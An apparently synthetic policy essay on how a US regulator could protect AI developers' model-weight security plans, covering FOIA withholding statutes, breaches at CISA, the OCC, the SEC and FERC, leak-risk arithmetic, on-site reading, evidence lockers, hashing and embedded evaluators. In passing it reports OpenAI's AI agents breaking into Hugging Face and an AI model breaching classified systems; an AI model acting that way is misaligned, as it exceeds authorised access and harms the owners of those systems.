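Since Exemption 4 would already protect most of a plan, Congress could leave the law alone. But the regulator would then have to argue over whether each page was commercial, and it might lose on the letters that list weaknesses. A developer that expected years of lawsuits might write a vaguer plan. A withholding statute would remove much of this uncertainty, and the simplest version would take two sentences:

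> Any information that a licensee submits under this Act, and any record that would reveal it, is exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code. The regulator shall withhold it from the public.

This would protect every plan and most of the regulator's letters. The strongest objection is that it would also protect bad regulators and careless companies. If the regulator let the licensee postpone replacing its cards for three years, outsiders could not use FOIA to find out. A company could put any embarrassing fact in its plan to keep the regulator from releasing it. The foreseeable-harm test would not apply, and a judge would ask only whether the information fell within the statute. People who could suffer if a stolen model helped someone make a weapon could not find out that there had been warnings.

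Congress has faced objections to statutory exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act before. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) describes widespread concern that the growing number of these exemptions would lead agencies to withhold information that people need. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*, federal law contains hundreds of them, and some protect narrow special interests.

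A narrower provision could protect the details that help an attacker and leave the regulator's record open:

> (1) Under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code, the regulator shall withhold from the public any part of a record that describes a specific measure protecting a licensee's model weights, or a weakness in such a measure, if disclosure could reasonably be expected to help someone steal or alter the weights. (2) Paragraph (1) covers records the regulator writes or receives. It does not cover the date of an inspection, a penalty, or the fact that someone has stolen weights. Nor does it cover the number and seriousness of the weaknesses found, once the licensee has fixed them or a year has passed. (3) Protection ends after five years unless the regulator finds in writing that disclosure would still help an attacker. (4) The regulator may use the information to grant, refuse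 or enforce a licence. This section does not limit disclosure to Congress, an inspector general or a court, or remove any protection a whistleblower would otherwise have. (5) This section continues to apply if the rest of this Act expires.

Under paragraph (1), the regulator could withhold its conclusion about Site C even though no company wrote it. It could also withhold a guard roster without proving that the roster was commercial. The journalist could still challenge a deletion by arguing that the deleted text would not help a thief, and a judge could check whether that was true.

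Paragraph (2) involves a harder compromise. If the regulator announced that one licensee had three serious weaknesses and its competitors had none, a foreign intelligence service would know which licensee to target first. Delaying the announcement until the licensee had fixed them would avoid this, and the one-year limit on the delay would give the licensee a reason to hurry. But some repairs take longer than a year, especially if they involve moving walls or replacing thousands of machines. The regulator would then have to publish the count while the weaknesses were still there, though it could keep their nature and location secret.

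## How regulators have leaked or lost sensitive information

US regulators have lost sensitive information to intruders and to the press, although it is often unclear how much the intruders took or who spoke to reporters. A withholding statute would stop officials from handing a licensee's security plan to a journalist, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal the regulator's copy, and a former official could still describe it to a reporter.

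### Why attackers go after regulators

A foreign intelligence service that wanted the security plans of a dozen licensees could break into all twelve companies, or into the one agency that holds every plan. The agency may be the easier target, since it cannot match what developers pay security staff and may have a contractor run its email. Once the service had all twelve plans, it could compare them and attack the developer with the weakest defences first.

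A regulator can also produce a document more dangerous than any it receives from companies. In 2013, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) used computer models of the electric grid to work out which substations an attacker would have to destroy to cause widespread blackouts. A senior official wrote that the analysis did not exist outside FERC and that it "approximates and optimizes attacks", according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2015). An AI regulator would create the same kind of document if it ranked its licensees by how easily a spy could steal from them.

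Inspectors, lawyers, computer contractors, officials at other agencies and congressional staff might need to read some of the regulator's files. The licensee can choose which of its own employees see its plan, but it cannot control whether any of these people see it.

A plan can get out through intrusion, insider disclosure, mishandling or lawful release. An intruder breaks into a computer or an office. An insider who is authorized to read the plan deliberately gives it to someone who isn't. Mishandling is carelessness, such as taking the drawings of Site C home on a personal laptop, and it may do no harm if nobody else opens the file. In a lawful release, the agency publishes something it is allowed to, and a reader learns more from it than officials intended. For example, FERC's published answers to senators name the people who sent and received certain messages in June 2013, which would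 help a spy looking for someone to recruit.

These routes need different defences. Encryption can stop an intruder from reading a copied file, but it can't stop an official who is allowed to open the file from leaking its contents.

### Chemical plants' security plans at CISA

The case most like a theft of AI security plans happened at CISA, which kept the security plans of high-risk chemical plants in an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. In January 2024 someone broke into the system's Ivanti Connect Secure device, which handles remote access, and installed a webshell, a program that accepts commands over the internet. The intruder used it several times over two days, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. CISA dates the intrusion to 23–26 January; it spotted the activity on the 26th and took the system offline.

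The site security plans described each plant's fences, locks, alarms and cyber defences. Other files in the system showed where those defences were and how plants stored and shipped their chemicals. The system also held the names and birth dates of people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks.

Nobody has shown that the intruder read any of this. CISA found no sign that the intruder got past the Ivanti device or took data out. It had encrypted the files and stored the keys where the intruder's type of access did not extend. It still declared a major incident because so many people and companies were at risk. CISA was reporting on its own breach, but the encryption is a specific reason to think the plans stayed secret.

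CISA (2024) wrote to the affected plants on 20 June, nearly five months after it discovered the intrusion. If someone stole the AI licensee's plan from the regulator in January and the warning took as long, the licensee would replace the cards at Site C in April as scheduled, and learn only in June that a foreign service might have known about the nine maintenance ports since January.

CISA could not warn the people on the terrorism-check lists directly because it had no authority to collect their addresses. It asked the plants to notify them or to send CISA their contact details. Holding less data limited what an intruder could take, but it also made the warnings slower and less certain to arrive.

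### Bank secrets in the Comptroller's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had a longer and more damaging breach. On 11 February 2025 Microsoft told the OCC that a service account, which is used by software rather than a person, was interacting strangely with staff mailboxes. The account had administrator privileges, and its logins came through a commercial service that hides a user's location. The OCC shut the account down the next day. The OCC (2025) confirmed in a letter to bank chief executives on 14 April that the intruder had accessed information that banks had provided for supervision.

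The intruder who breached the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) got into more than 100 accounts and about 150,000 emails. Reports disagree on when the breach began. Finextra gives June 2023, which would mean it went unnoticed for about twenty months, and WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* gives May 2024, which would mean about nine. In April 2025 it was still unclear who the intruder was.

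The stolen emails may have included descriptions of the banks' defences as well as financial data. Banks regularly send the OCC vulnerability assessments and reports on their cybersecurity, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Some of what they send also reveals the contents of National Security Letters, which government agencies use to obtain information for secret investigations. As of mid-April, the OCC had not told banks whether the stolen emails included any security information.

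The National Security Letters show how threat intelligence could leak indirectly. An agency might give the AI licensee a tearline warning about its remote-management cards. If the licensee then emailed the regulator to explain why it was replacing the cards early, the warning would be in a mailbox the agency did not control.

The OCC intruder read ordinary mailboxes and their attachments. Banks could already send files to the OCC through two dedicated systems, and there is no report that the intruder got into either. An AI regulator that kept every plan in a well-guarded database could still lose one to an intruder if one inspector emailed it to another.

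In its first full statement, on 8 April, the OCC (2025) quoted its acting head, Rodney Hood, who blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". He also promised accountability for any internal warnings that staff had missed. The OCC later said it had tightened its oversight of contractor-led email management.

S&P Global, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that many banks heard about the breach from the press. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America did too, according to Banking Dive, which also cites the Journal. Citigroup kept sending it, but it was under an OCC enforcement order, and a company in that position may not feel free to object.

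The OCC's examiners could still read what they needed at the banks' offices, so David Weber, a former enforcement lawyer at the OCC, seems to have overstated the problem when he told Bloomberg that the banks' response signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". But an AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen licensees, and if three stopped sending files, it would be unable to monitor much of the industry until it could put inspectors on site.

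### Earnings results and clearance files

In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies can submit test filings to check that EDGAR will process the real ones, and some had included actual earnings they had not yet announced. The SEC (2019) alleges that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got round the login controls and copied these files. Traders working with him allegedly bought and sold shares before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million.

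The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not discover the suspicious trading until August 2017, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The SEC told the public on 20 September 2017. Jay Clayton, who was then its chairman and now leads the Super Intelligence Force, said at first that he believed the intruders had not obtained personal information. Further analysis showed that one test filing contained the names, birth dates and social security numbers of two people, The Hedge Fund Journal reported.

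The traders left records with their brokers, which helped the SEC work out what they had stolen. A foreign intelligence service that read a licensee's security plan would have no reason to trade on it. The first visible sign of the breach might be the theft of the model weights, perhaps two years later.

The companies could have reduced the damage by putting invented numbers in their test filings. An AI licensee would make the same mistake if it tested the regulator's filing system with its real network diagram.

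The theft of security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management, which became public in 2015, was confirmed and far larger. The office is not a regulator, but it had collected the private histories of millions of people in one place. A licensee can move its guards and rebuild its network if it learns that its security plan was stolen, but employees whose clearance files are stolen cannot change their relatives or past debts. An AI regulator should therefore worry at least as much about the background checks it holds as about the floor plans.

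### The grid study and the newspaper

FERC lost control of its grid study without being hacked. Its chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, ordered the study in early 2013, and from June to October he and his staff showed parts of it to utilities, other agencies and congressional staff. He wanted the utilities to protect their substations better. Some of his staff feared that the study would help terrorists, and one senior official asked him to use made-up substations in the briefings, but he refused.

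FERC collected 106 signed nondisclosure agreements, but not every official or congressional aide who got access had signed one. Staff also labelled versions of the study inconsistently. A portable device and a personal laptop containing parts of it left the building without the required approval. The inspector general did not report that an outsider had obtained anything from either device.

On 13 March 2014, the Wall Street Journal published the study's main conclusion. As E&E News summarised it, saboteurs could black out the country for weeks or months by knocking out nine of its 55,000 substations on a hot summer day. It is not publicly known who gave the study to the newspaper. FERC told senators that no current employee had done so. Wellinghoff, who had left FERC in 2013, said he had discussed the vulnerabilities in general terms with at least one journalist but denied releasing specifics.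 The inspector general could not fully reconcile Wellinghoff's account with that of FERC's staff, partly because his mailbox contained no emails from a key period in October and November 2013.

Officials then disagreed about how secret the study was. In April 2014 experts at the Energy Department confirmed that at least one presentation should have been classified from the start, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). By August FERC had described the scenarios as hypothetical and based on public documents, and that month the department decided the material was unclassified. The department also concluded that losing the substations would leave isolated areas with power rather than cause a total blackout.

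FERC had a practical reason to want that answer, since utilities without clearances could not have read a classified study of their own substations. The inspector general replied that the government could have cleared some of the utilities' staff. He also observed that FERC had discredited its own analysis by arguing that the analysis was harmless. If an AI regulator left a memo about Site C unclassified so that the engineers could read it, a leak might go unpunished. The inspector general confirmed that FERC apparently could not penalise former government employees, or people who had never worked for the government, for disclosing sensitive unclassified information. Congress gave FERC a statutory category for such information later in 2015.

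Wellinghoff caused another dispute in March 2015, when he showed part of a nonpublic video deposition at a public conference. The deposition came from a FERC investigation of an energy trading firm, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert*. A FERC employee and the firm's lawyer complained that he may have had no authority to show it. Wellinghoff had this nonpublic material more than a year after he left FERC, although it did not concern anyone's security.

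The table separates what is known about the four regulators from what is not.

| Regulator | Way out | Time before detection | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Flawed or exposed remote-access device | About three days | Someone controlled the device | That he read or took any plan |
| OCC, disclosed 2025 | Service account with administrator privileges | About nine or twenty months | He accessed bank supervision information | That he obtained details of banks' defences |
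| SEC, 2016 | Software flaw in test filings | Months at most, but a year or so to discover the trading | Outsiders accessed nonpublic filings | Parts of the SEC's case against the traders |
| FERC, 2013–14 | Briefings, a laptop and at least one talkative insider | None, because a newspaper published the findings | The press obtained the main conclusion | Who supplied it |

### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

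More recent breaches have hit agencies that would supply or handle threat intelligence. In late November 2026 the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the agency that analyses satellite images discovered a breach of an unclassified system they use to study public information. Officials believe the hackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool a Chinese engineer released in July, according to Cox Media Group's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Separately, hackers got into an Air Force cloud platform in early 2026 and into the FBI's national law enforcement database, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts not impacted* (2026).

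In July 2025, hackers breached the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document software. The agency was one of at least 100 victims. An Energy Department spokesman confirmed the breach, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). Microsoft said that three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaw since at least 7 July, according to Salem's *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (2025), but this does not show which group, if any of them, breached the agency. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites a person familiar with the breach who knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information.

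The agency's contractors can also mishandle information. In September 2025, the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) opened an investigation into the use of unapproved computers for classified information at a California laboratory that a contractor runs for the department. The notice is not a finding that anyone broke the rules.

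In July 2026 the United States and more than a dozen allies warned of a Russian campaign against email systems, including those of federal agencies and the energy sector. Lyngaas (2026), in *New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails of US nuclear scientists*, reported that opening a message was enough to let the attackers steal three months of email and the organisation's whole directory. The warning gave no specifics about the agencies targeted. At an AI regulator, three months of email would probably contain several letters about weaknesses like those at Site C, and the directory would show which inspectors to approach.

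Most of the systems known to have been breached were unclassified, and a regulator would keep a security plan marked CUI on that kind of system. Classified systems may be safer, since agencies generally keep them off the internet. But the government has more reason to hide a breach of a classified system, so the difference may be smaller than it appears from public records. Senator Mark Warner reportedly said in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had breached classified systems. His account is disputed, and on its own it does not show that a foreign intelligence service could do the same.

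### The chance that someone leaks a plan

A security licence adds copies of the plan, and each copy adds some risk. All the percentages from here on are invented. Suppose that in a given year the licensee has a 4% chance of leaking its plan, the regulator has a 2% chance, and an outside assessor who also holds a copy has a 1% chance. If the leaks are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 93.1%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

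1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 6.9%

If only the licensee held the information, the chance of a leak would be 4%. The leaks might not be independent, because all three organisations could use the same flawed software and lose their copies in the same week. That would lower the chance of at least one leak, because leaks would tend to fall in the same years, but never below the licensee's 4%. The chance could not exceed 7%, the sum of the three organisations' individual chances. Assuming independence therefore makes little difference to this figure.

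The regulator adds little to the chance that any plan leaks, but more to the chance that all of them leak together. Suppose each of twelve licensees independently has a 4% chance of leaking its own plan in a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96¹², or about 39%, and adding the regulator's 2% raises this only to about 40%. The chance that all twelve licensees leak their plans in the same year is practically zero. But one thorough breach of the regulator would expose all twelve plans, and at 2% a year that would happen about once in fifty years.

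That would be worse than twelve separate leaks spread over a decade. All the licensees would need new locks, network designs and guard rosters in the same month, and they would compete for the same few specialists. In the meantime, the foreign service could choose the easiest target.

### When a licence would make theft more likely

More leaks do not mean that the licence is a mistake, because the regulator may also make the licensee fix its weaknesses. Three quantities decide whether the licence reduces the chance that someone steals the weights:

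- G is the security gain, meaning how far the regulator's demands reduce the yearly chance of theft while the plan stays secret.
- L is the chance that the plan leaks from a copy that exists because of the licence.
- E is the extra chance of theft that a leaked plan creates.

On average, leaks from the regulator add L × E to the chance of theft, so the licence helps only if:

G > L × E

Suppose that without a licence, the licensee would have a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a year. The regulator makes it lock the nine ports and hire a second night engineer, which reduces the chance to 8%, so G is 2 percentage points. If a foreign service had the plan, the chance would rise by 30 points, to 38%, so E is 30 points. If the chance of a leak at the regulator (L) is 2%, L × E is 0.6 points. The overall chance of theft is then 8.6%, which is lower than 10%, so the licence is worth having.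 It would not be worth having if L exceeded 2 ÷ 30, or about 6.7%.

If the assessor also keeps a copy, L rises to about 3% and the loss to 0.9 points. The calculation mostly excludes the licensee's own 4%, because the licensee would need some sort of plan anyway. But a company that writes down its drill times only because the regulator asks for them makes its own copy more dangerous too, and that extra danger counts against the licence.

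The result is worse if plans stay useful for years. Suppose a stolen plan is useful for five years, the regulator has a 2% chance of leaking it in each of them, and nobody notices. By the end of the fifth year, there is a 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, chance that a foreign service has a useful copy. Multiplied by 30 points, that is 2.9 points, more than the 2 points the licence gained. A quick warning would lower E, because the licensee could change whatever the plan described. The OCC's breach went undetected for nine or twenty months, and CISA took five months to write to chemical plants. Such delays would therefore be harmful even if neither agency were breached often.

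The same regulator could help one developer and harm another. A developer with excellent defences might gain 0.4 points from the regulator's demands but lose 0.6 through leaks. Its lawyers could truthfully tell a court that the licence made its weights less safe. A careless developer might gain 6 points. If the two had similar models, a foreign intelligence service would probably attack the careless one, so the licence could still make theft less likely overall.

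Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. The breaches above do not show how often regulators leak, because they include only the cases that somebody noticed. They also do not show how much a stolen plan would help a thief, because none of them is known to have led to a break-in at a company.

The test gives a clear answer in one case without any estimates. The chemical programme's authority lapsed on 28 July 2023, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Site Security Plan (SSP) Revisions*. After that, keeping the plans no longer gave CISA any power to improve a plant's security, so G was close to zero. The plans were still in the system six months later, when the intruder reached the Ivanti device.

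## Inspecting a security plan without taking a copy

If CISA's inspectors had read each chemical plant's security plan at the plant and left it there, the January 2024 intruder could not have reached the plans through CISA. An AI regulator could also read plans on site, borrow each one briefly, or receive only an outside assessor's verdict. Each method reduces what a thief could steal from the regulator, but it also gives the regulator less to work with.

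### Reading at the licensee's offices

With on-site reading, the licensee keeps the plan and an inspector visits to read it. At Site C she could read the page about the nine maintenance ports, then walk into the server hall and count them. She would leave with a short written finding. If she later needed a detail she had not written down, she would have to go back.

A resident inspector works at the site all year, as bank examiners do at large banks and NRC inspectors do at nuclear plants. The inspector could turn up at 3 a.m. to see whether one engineer really covers all three sites. But they may start to think of the staff as colleagues, and a foreign intelligence service would have one more person near the model weights to try to recruit.

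Until June 2022, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces grid standards under FERC's supervision, could inspect some of the US electricity sector's most sensitive documents only on the companies' premises. The documents were evidence of compliance with CIP-014, a standard that requires companies to identify the substations whose loss could cause widespread blackouts, write security plans for them and have an outsider review the work. During the pandemic, some companies refused to let auditors in, and some also refused to show the documents over a secure video link. NERC said that it then could not check compliance until each company relented, according to FERC's *Order Approving Modifications to the Compliance Section of Reliability Standard CIP-014* (2022).

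NERC asked FERC to drop the on-site rule. The utilities' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, objected that its members used false names for these substations even in internal discussions, and that a central system could expose the whole industry's information to a hostile state. FERC sided with NERC. It found that on-site review made it harder for auditors to study the evidence in depth, and that late or inadequate checks were also a risk.

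This is the best real test of on-site reading, and it went badly, although FERC did not say how many refusals there were. An AI regulator might get better access, because it could suspend the licence of a developer that refused to let its inspectors in.

A regulator that inspects a security plan without taking a copy would still have trouble with the volume of material. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside researchers who investigated had six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. An inspector with thousands of network configuration files would also need software to search them.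 She should bring her own, because the licensee's search tool might miss files the licensee doesn't want her to find.

### The Secure Evidence Locker

NERC replaced the on-site rule with a system of temporary copies. A utility uploads its evidence to the Secure Evidence Locker, which encrypts the files immediately and stores each company's files separately. Auditors read them there and cannot extract them. NERC makes no backups and deletes the files when the audit ends, so only the auditors' findings and notes remain.

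FERC approved funding for the ERO Secure Evidence Locker in June 2020. NERC's *FERC Issues Letter Order Approving Financing for ERO Secure Evidence Locker Development* gave as a reason for building it that attackers constantly look for information about the grid. Two regional bodies already used something similar.

A copy of a company's evidence can last for months. Under Barber's *Initial Engagement Submissions*, a guide from the Texas regional body, companies upload their first evidence at the 90-day mark, well before the formal audit. Auditors then ask questions and visit the site only if they need to.

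NERC told FERC that the locker would hold little CIP-014 evidence at any one time. A similar limit would be only partly reassuring for an AI regulator. If the regulator audited one of its twelve licensees each month and kept each plan for three months, it would hold three plans on an average day instead of twelve. But an intruder who stayed for nine months, the shorter estimate of how long the breach at the Comptroller's office lasted, would see all twelve.

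The Edison Electric Institute also complained that a company could not verify that NERC had deleted its files, and FERC relied on NERC's description of the process. A ban on extracting files also does not stop an auditor from photographing the screen.

A utility can instead build its own locker and let the auditors log in. In 2023 NPCC, the regional body for the Northeast, offered utilities three ways to show CIP-014 evidence: auditors could view the files directly on a company system, log in by remote desktop, or read them in NERC's locker. The institute warned that some companies would require auditors to complete training and background checks, which the auditors might refuse. FERC saw no specific evidence that this had happened.

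A licensee that keeps its security plan in its own locker could cut off the regulator's access at any moment, and would have a log of the pages the inspector opened. If she returned three times to the page on remote-management cards, the licensee, or a spy among its system administrators, could guess what an intelligence agency had told her. She should therefore open every page on every visit.

A supervised reading room would avoid that problem. The licensee's courier would bring an encrypted drive to a room in the regulator's building, officials would read the plan on an offline computer for two days, and the courier would take the drive back. Officials could read the plan alongside the classified threat report, which they could rarely do at the licensee's offices. They would leave their phones outside and lock their notes in the regulator's safe. Those notes could be the most damaging documents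 in the building if leaked, because they would contain only the important details. The arrangement would fail if the room contained a recorder like the one behind OpenAI's television.

### Passing on a finding instead of the evidence

The regulator could also have someone else read the plan. The Pentagon does this through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks many contractors against SP 800-171. Depending on the CMMC level, the contractor assesses itself, hires an authorised assessor or is assessed by a government team.

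Under the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, an outside assessor examines a contractor's documents, interviews staff and watches them work, but takes none of the documents away, according to the Department of Defense. The contractor must keep the documents for six years. The assessor uploads a final report and any certificate to a Pentagon database. Once the Pentagon applies CMMC to a contract, officials will not award it to a company without a current passing result, according to the Federal Register (2024). Contractors must also affirm that they remain compliant.

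This approach shifts some of the sensitive information from the Pentagon to the assessor. The Code of Federal Regulations requires assessment firms to keep their own records for six years, including anything they wrote during the assessment. An assessor's notes on the nine ports would be as useful to a thief as the licensee's plan. The rules reduce this danger by having a government team assess each firm's security.

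Passing the assessment also shows only that the licensee met the standard the assessor used. An assessor without a clearance would not know that a foreign service attacks these cards from a maintenance laptop. The regulator could tell the assessor to check the ports, but that instruction would hint at how the attack works.

CMMC is only partly in operation because a shortage of assessors helped halt its expansion in July. An AI regulator with a dozen licensees would need far fewer assessors, though it would want better ones.

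### A fingerprint of the plan

If the licensee keeps the only copy, it could quietly rewrite the plan after a theft. A cryptographic hash prevents this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 with the common function SHA-256) that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing "34 minutes" to "4 minutes" on one page changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different plan with the same fingerprint.

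In January, the licensee files a cryptographic hash of its security plan with the regulator and keeps the plan itself. In June, an inspector runs the licensee's copy of the plan through the same hash function. If the two hashes match, she is reading the same text the licensee had in January.

CMMC assessments already work this way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor hashes its evidence with a government-approved function and gives the assessor a list of file names, hash values and the function used, which the assessor uploads. File names need care because one like "Site_C_unpatched_cards.pdf" can reveal a good deal even if nobody opens the file.

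Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to a long plan, but a thief could guess a short page. If he knew that it read "Response time at Site C: __ minutes", he could hash sixty versions and see which one matched. The licensee can stop him by adding a long random number to the page before hashing it:

fingerprint = H(random number, page)

If the random number is 128 bits long, the thief would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ values (about 3 × 10³⁸) for each version of the page. The licensee keeps the number with the page and shows both to the inspector.

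A matching fingerprint proves only that the text has not changed, not that the plan is true, complete or adequate, or that anyone follows it. A licensee could file the fingerprint of a false plan in January and produce the same false plan in June. It could also say it had lost the file, and the regulator could not rebuild the text from the fingerprint. The licence should therefore treat a missing file as a violation. An honest licensee could also fail the check, because opening an old file in new software and saving it again can change the fingerprint even if every word is the same.

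### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees.

In October, Anthropic gave company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the deleted text.

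According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six evaluators are doing. A security regulator that sent the same inspectors to competing developers would need similar information barriers.

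Anthropic's other arrangements are more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

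OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It says assessors will see some of what its researchers see, including source code and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this is well short of an employee's access. Apollo's team of six will stay four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

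These evaluators study how models behave and whether the developer would notice a model misbehaving. No published agreement appears to include testing whether a spy could steal the weights. The terms of these agreements are still worth studying because they are the first real attempt to let outsiders read a frontier developer's secrets without taking a copy.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "security risks". The same term would ruin a security inspection, because a licensee could cite such risks for every page of its security plan.

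One of Apollo's publication rules would also be useful. Apollo may publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An inspector could apply the same rule when the night engineer at Site C says that the drills went badly and her managers won't put it in writing.

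The engineer may prefer not to talk to an inspector. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. A licence should let employees answer an inspector's questions without asking their employer first.

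It is too early to judge how well embedding works. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, before it had anyone inside the company, METR (2026) published a review which found that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can cover a company of Anthropic's size. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff.

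### What the regulator still has to store

Even a regulator that takes no copies of security plans will still hold findings, repair deadlines and fingerprints. It should keep these on a system with no connection to its email, because an intruder at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found confidential information about banks in ordinary mailboxes.

To enforce need to know, each licensee's files should have a separate compartment with its own encryption key. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A regulator could file its findings under "Licensee 7, Site 3" and keep the list of matching names in a safe. Codenames help less when there are only a dozen licensees and a detail such as a nearby dam can identify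 one of them.

The system should log every page that anyone opens, and its administrators should not be able to edit the log. Someone also has to review the log. After a breach, it would show whose plans had been opened and therefore which licensees had to change their security measures.

Every record needs a deletion date that suits its contents. The regulator could delete a finding about the old cards once an inspector had seen the new ones, but a floor plan would be dangerous for as long as the building stood. Federal agencies cannot destroy records whenever they like, so the regulator would have to agree on a schedule with the National Archives.

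The regulator should also have a legal duty to tell licensees about its own breaches. It could have 72 hours from the first reasonable suspicion of a breach to warn every licensee whose files an intruder might have reached. CISA took nearly five months to write to chemical plants after its own breach. An intelligence agency might want to watch the intruder before anyone reacted, so the law could allow a short delay with a fixed limit.

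Assessors also need a duty to report breaches. In August, according to its *Updates*, METR announced that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR disclosed this even though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

### Whether a regulator can manage without records

The obvious objection is that a regulator without records cannot compare licensees, prove a violation or survive the departure of its inspectors.

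Turnover is the easiest of these to deal with. A new inspector can read the plan again and use the fingerprint to check that it is the version her predecessor read. Sending two inspectors to each of twelve licensees for ten days, four times a year, would take 960 working days a year, or between four and five full-time jobs, which a regulator could afford. The regulator would still lose the departing inspector's sense of which managers exaggerate, but keeping a full archive would not prevent that.

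To prove a violation, the regulator needs evidence that will stand up in court. Two inspectors could sign each finding on the day of the inspection, and the licensee would either countersign it or record its disagreement. The licensee would keep the pages behind each finding for six years, as CMMC requires of contractors, and the regulator could demand them for a hearing.

Comparing licensees is harder if the regulator keeps no copies of their plans. Inspectors can put the same questions to every licensee and record the answers, such as whether guards reach the server hall within ten minutes, but they can't foresee every question. Suppose an agency learned of an attack on one make of cooling controller. A regulator that held the plans of all twelve licensees could quietly search them and warn the two that used it. Without the plans, it would have to ask all twelve, and in doing so would reveal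 to them what the agency knew. To avoid this, the regulator needs some information on file before the warning arrives.

### One plan in three tiers

A licence could sort the parts of the licensee's security plan by how much each would help a thief and how quickly the regulator might need it. The table sorts them this way.

| Part of the plan | Tier | What the regulator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Standing commitments, such as "no one person can copy a complete set of weights" | Filed | The full text |
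| Makes and models of hardware, without sites or quantities | Filed | The list, on an offline computer |
| Deadlines for serious repairs | Filed | "One repair due by 30 April", without the site |
| Network design, alarm layout and maintenance ports | Read on site | A fingerprint and a signed finding |
| Night staffing and drill times | Read on site | A fingerprint and whether the times were acceptable |
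| Background checks on the sixty people who can read the weights | Attested | An assessor's statement that she sampled fifteen files, with the result |
| Staff training and the disposal of old drives | Attested | A yearly statement signed by a senior manager |

The attested parts still need evidence. Texas RE's *Self-Certification Process* requires utilities that certify their own compliance to upload supporting documents and explain how the documents support the conclusion. An AI licensee could instead keep the documents itself, and the assessor could ask to see any of them without notice.

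In January an inspector reads the network section at Site C and learns about the nine ports and the 34-minute drill. She has the licensee lock the ports that afternoon. She records her finding as "Licensee 7, Site 3: slow response to an unauthorised connection, temporary fix in place, check again after 30 April". The licensee files the section's fingerprint.

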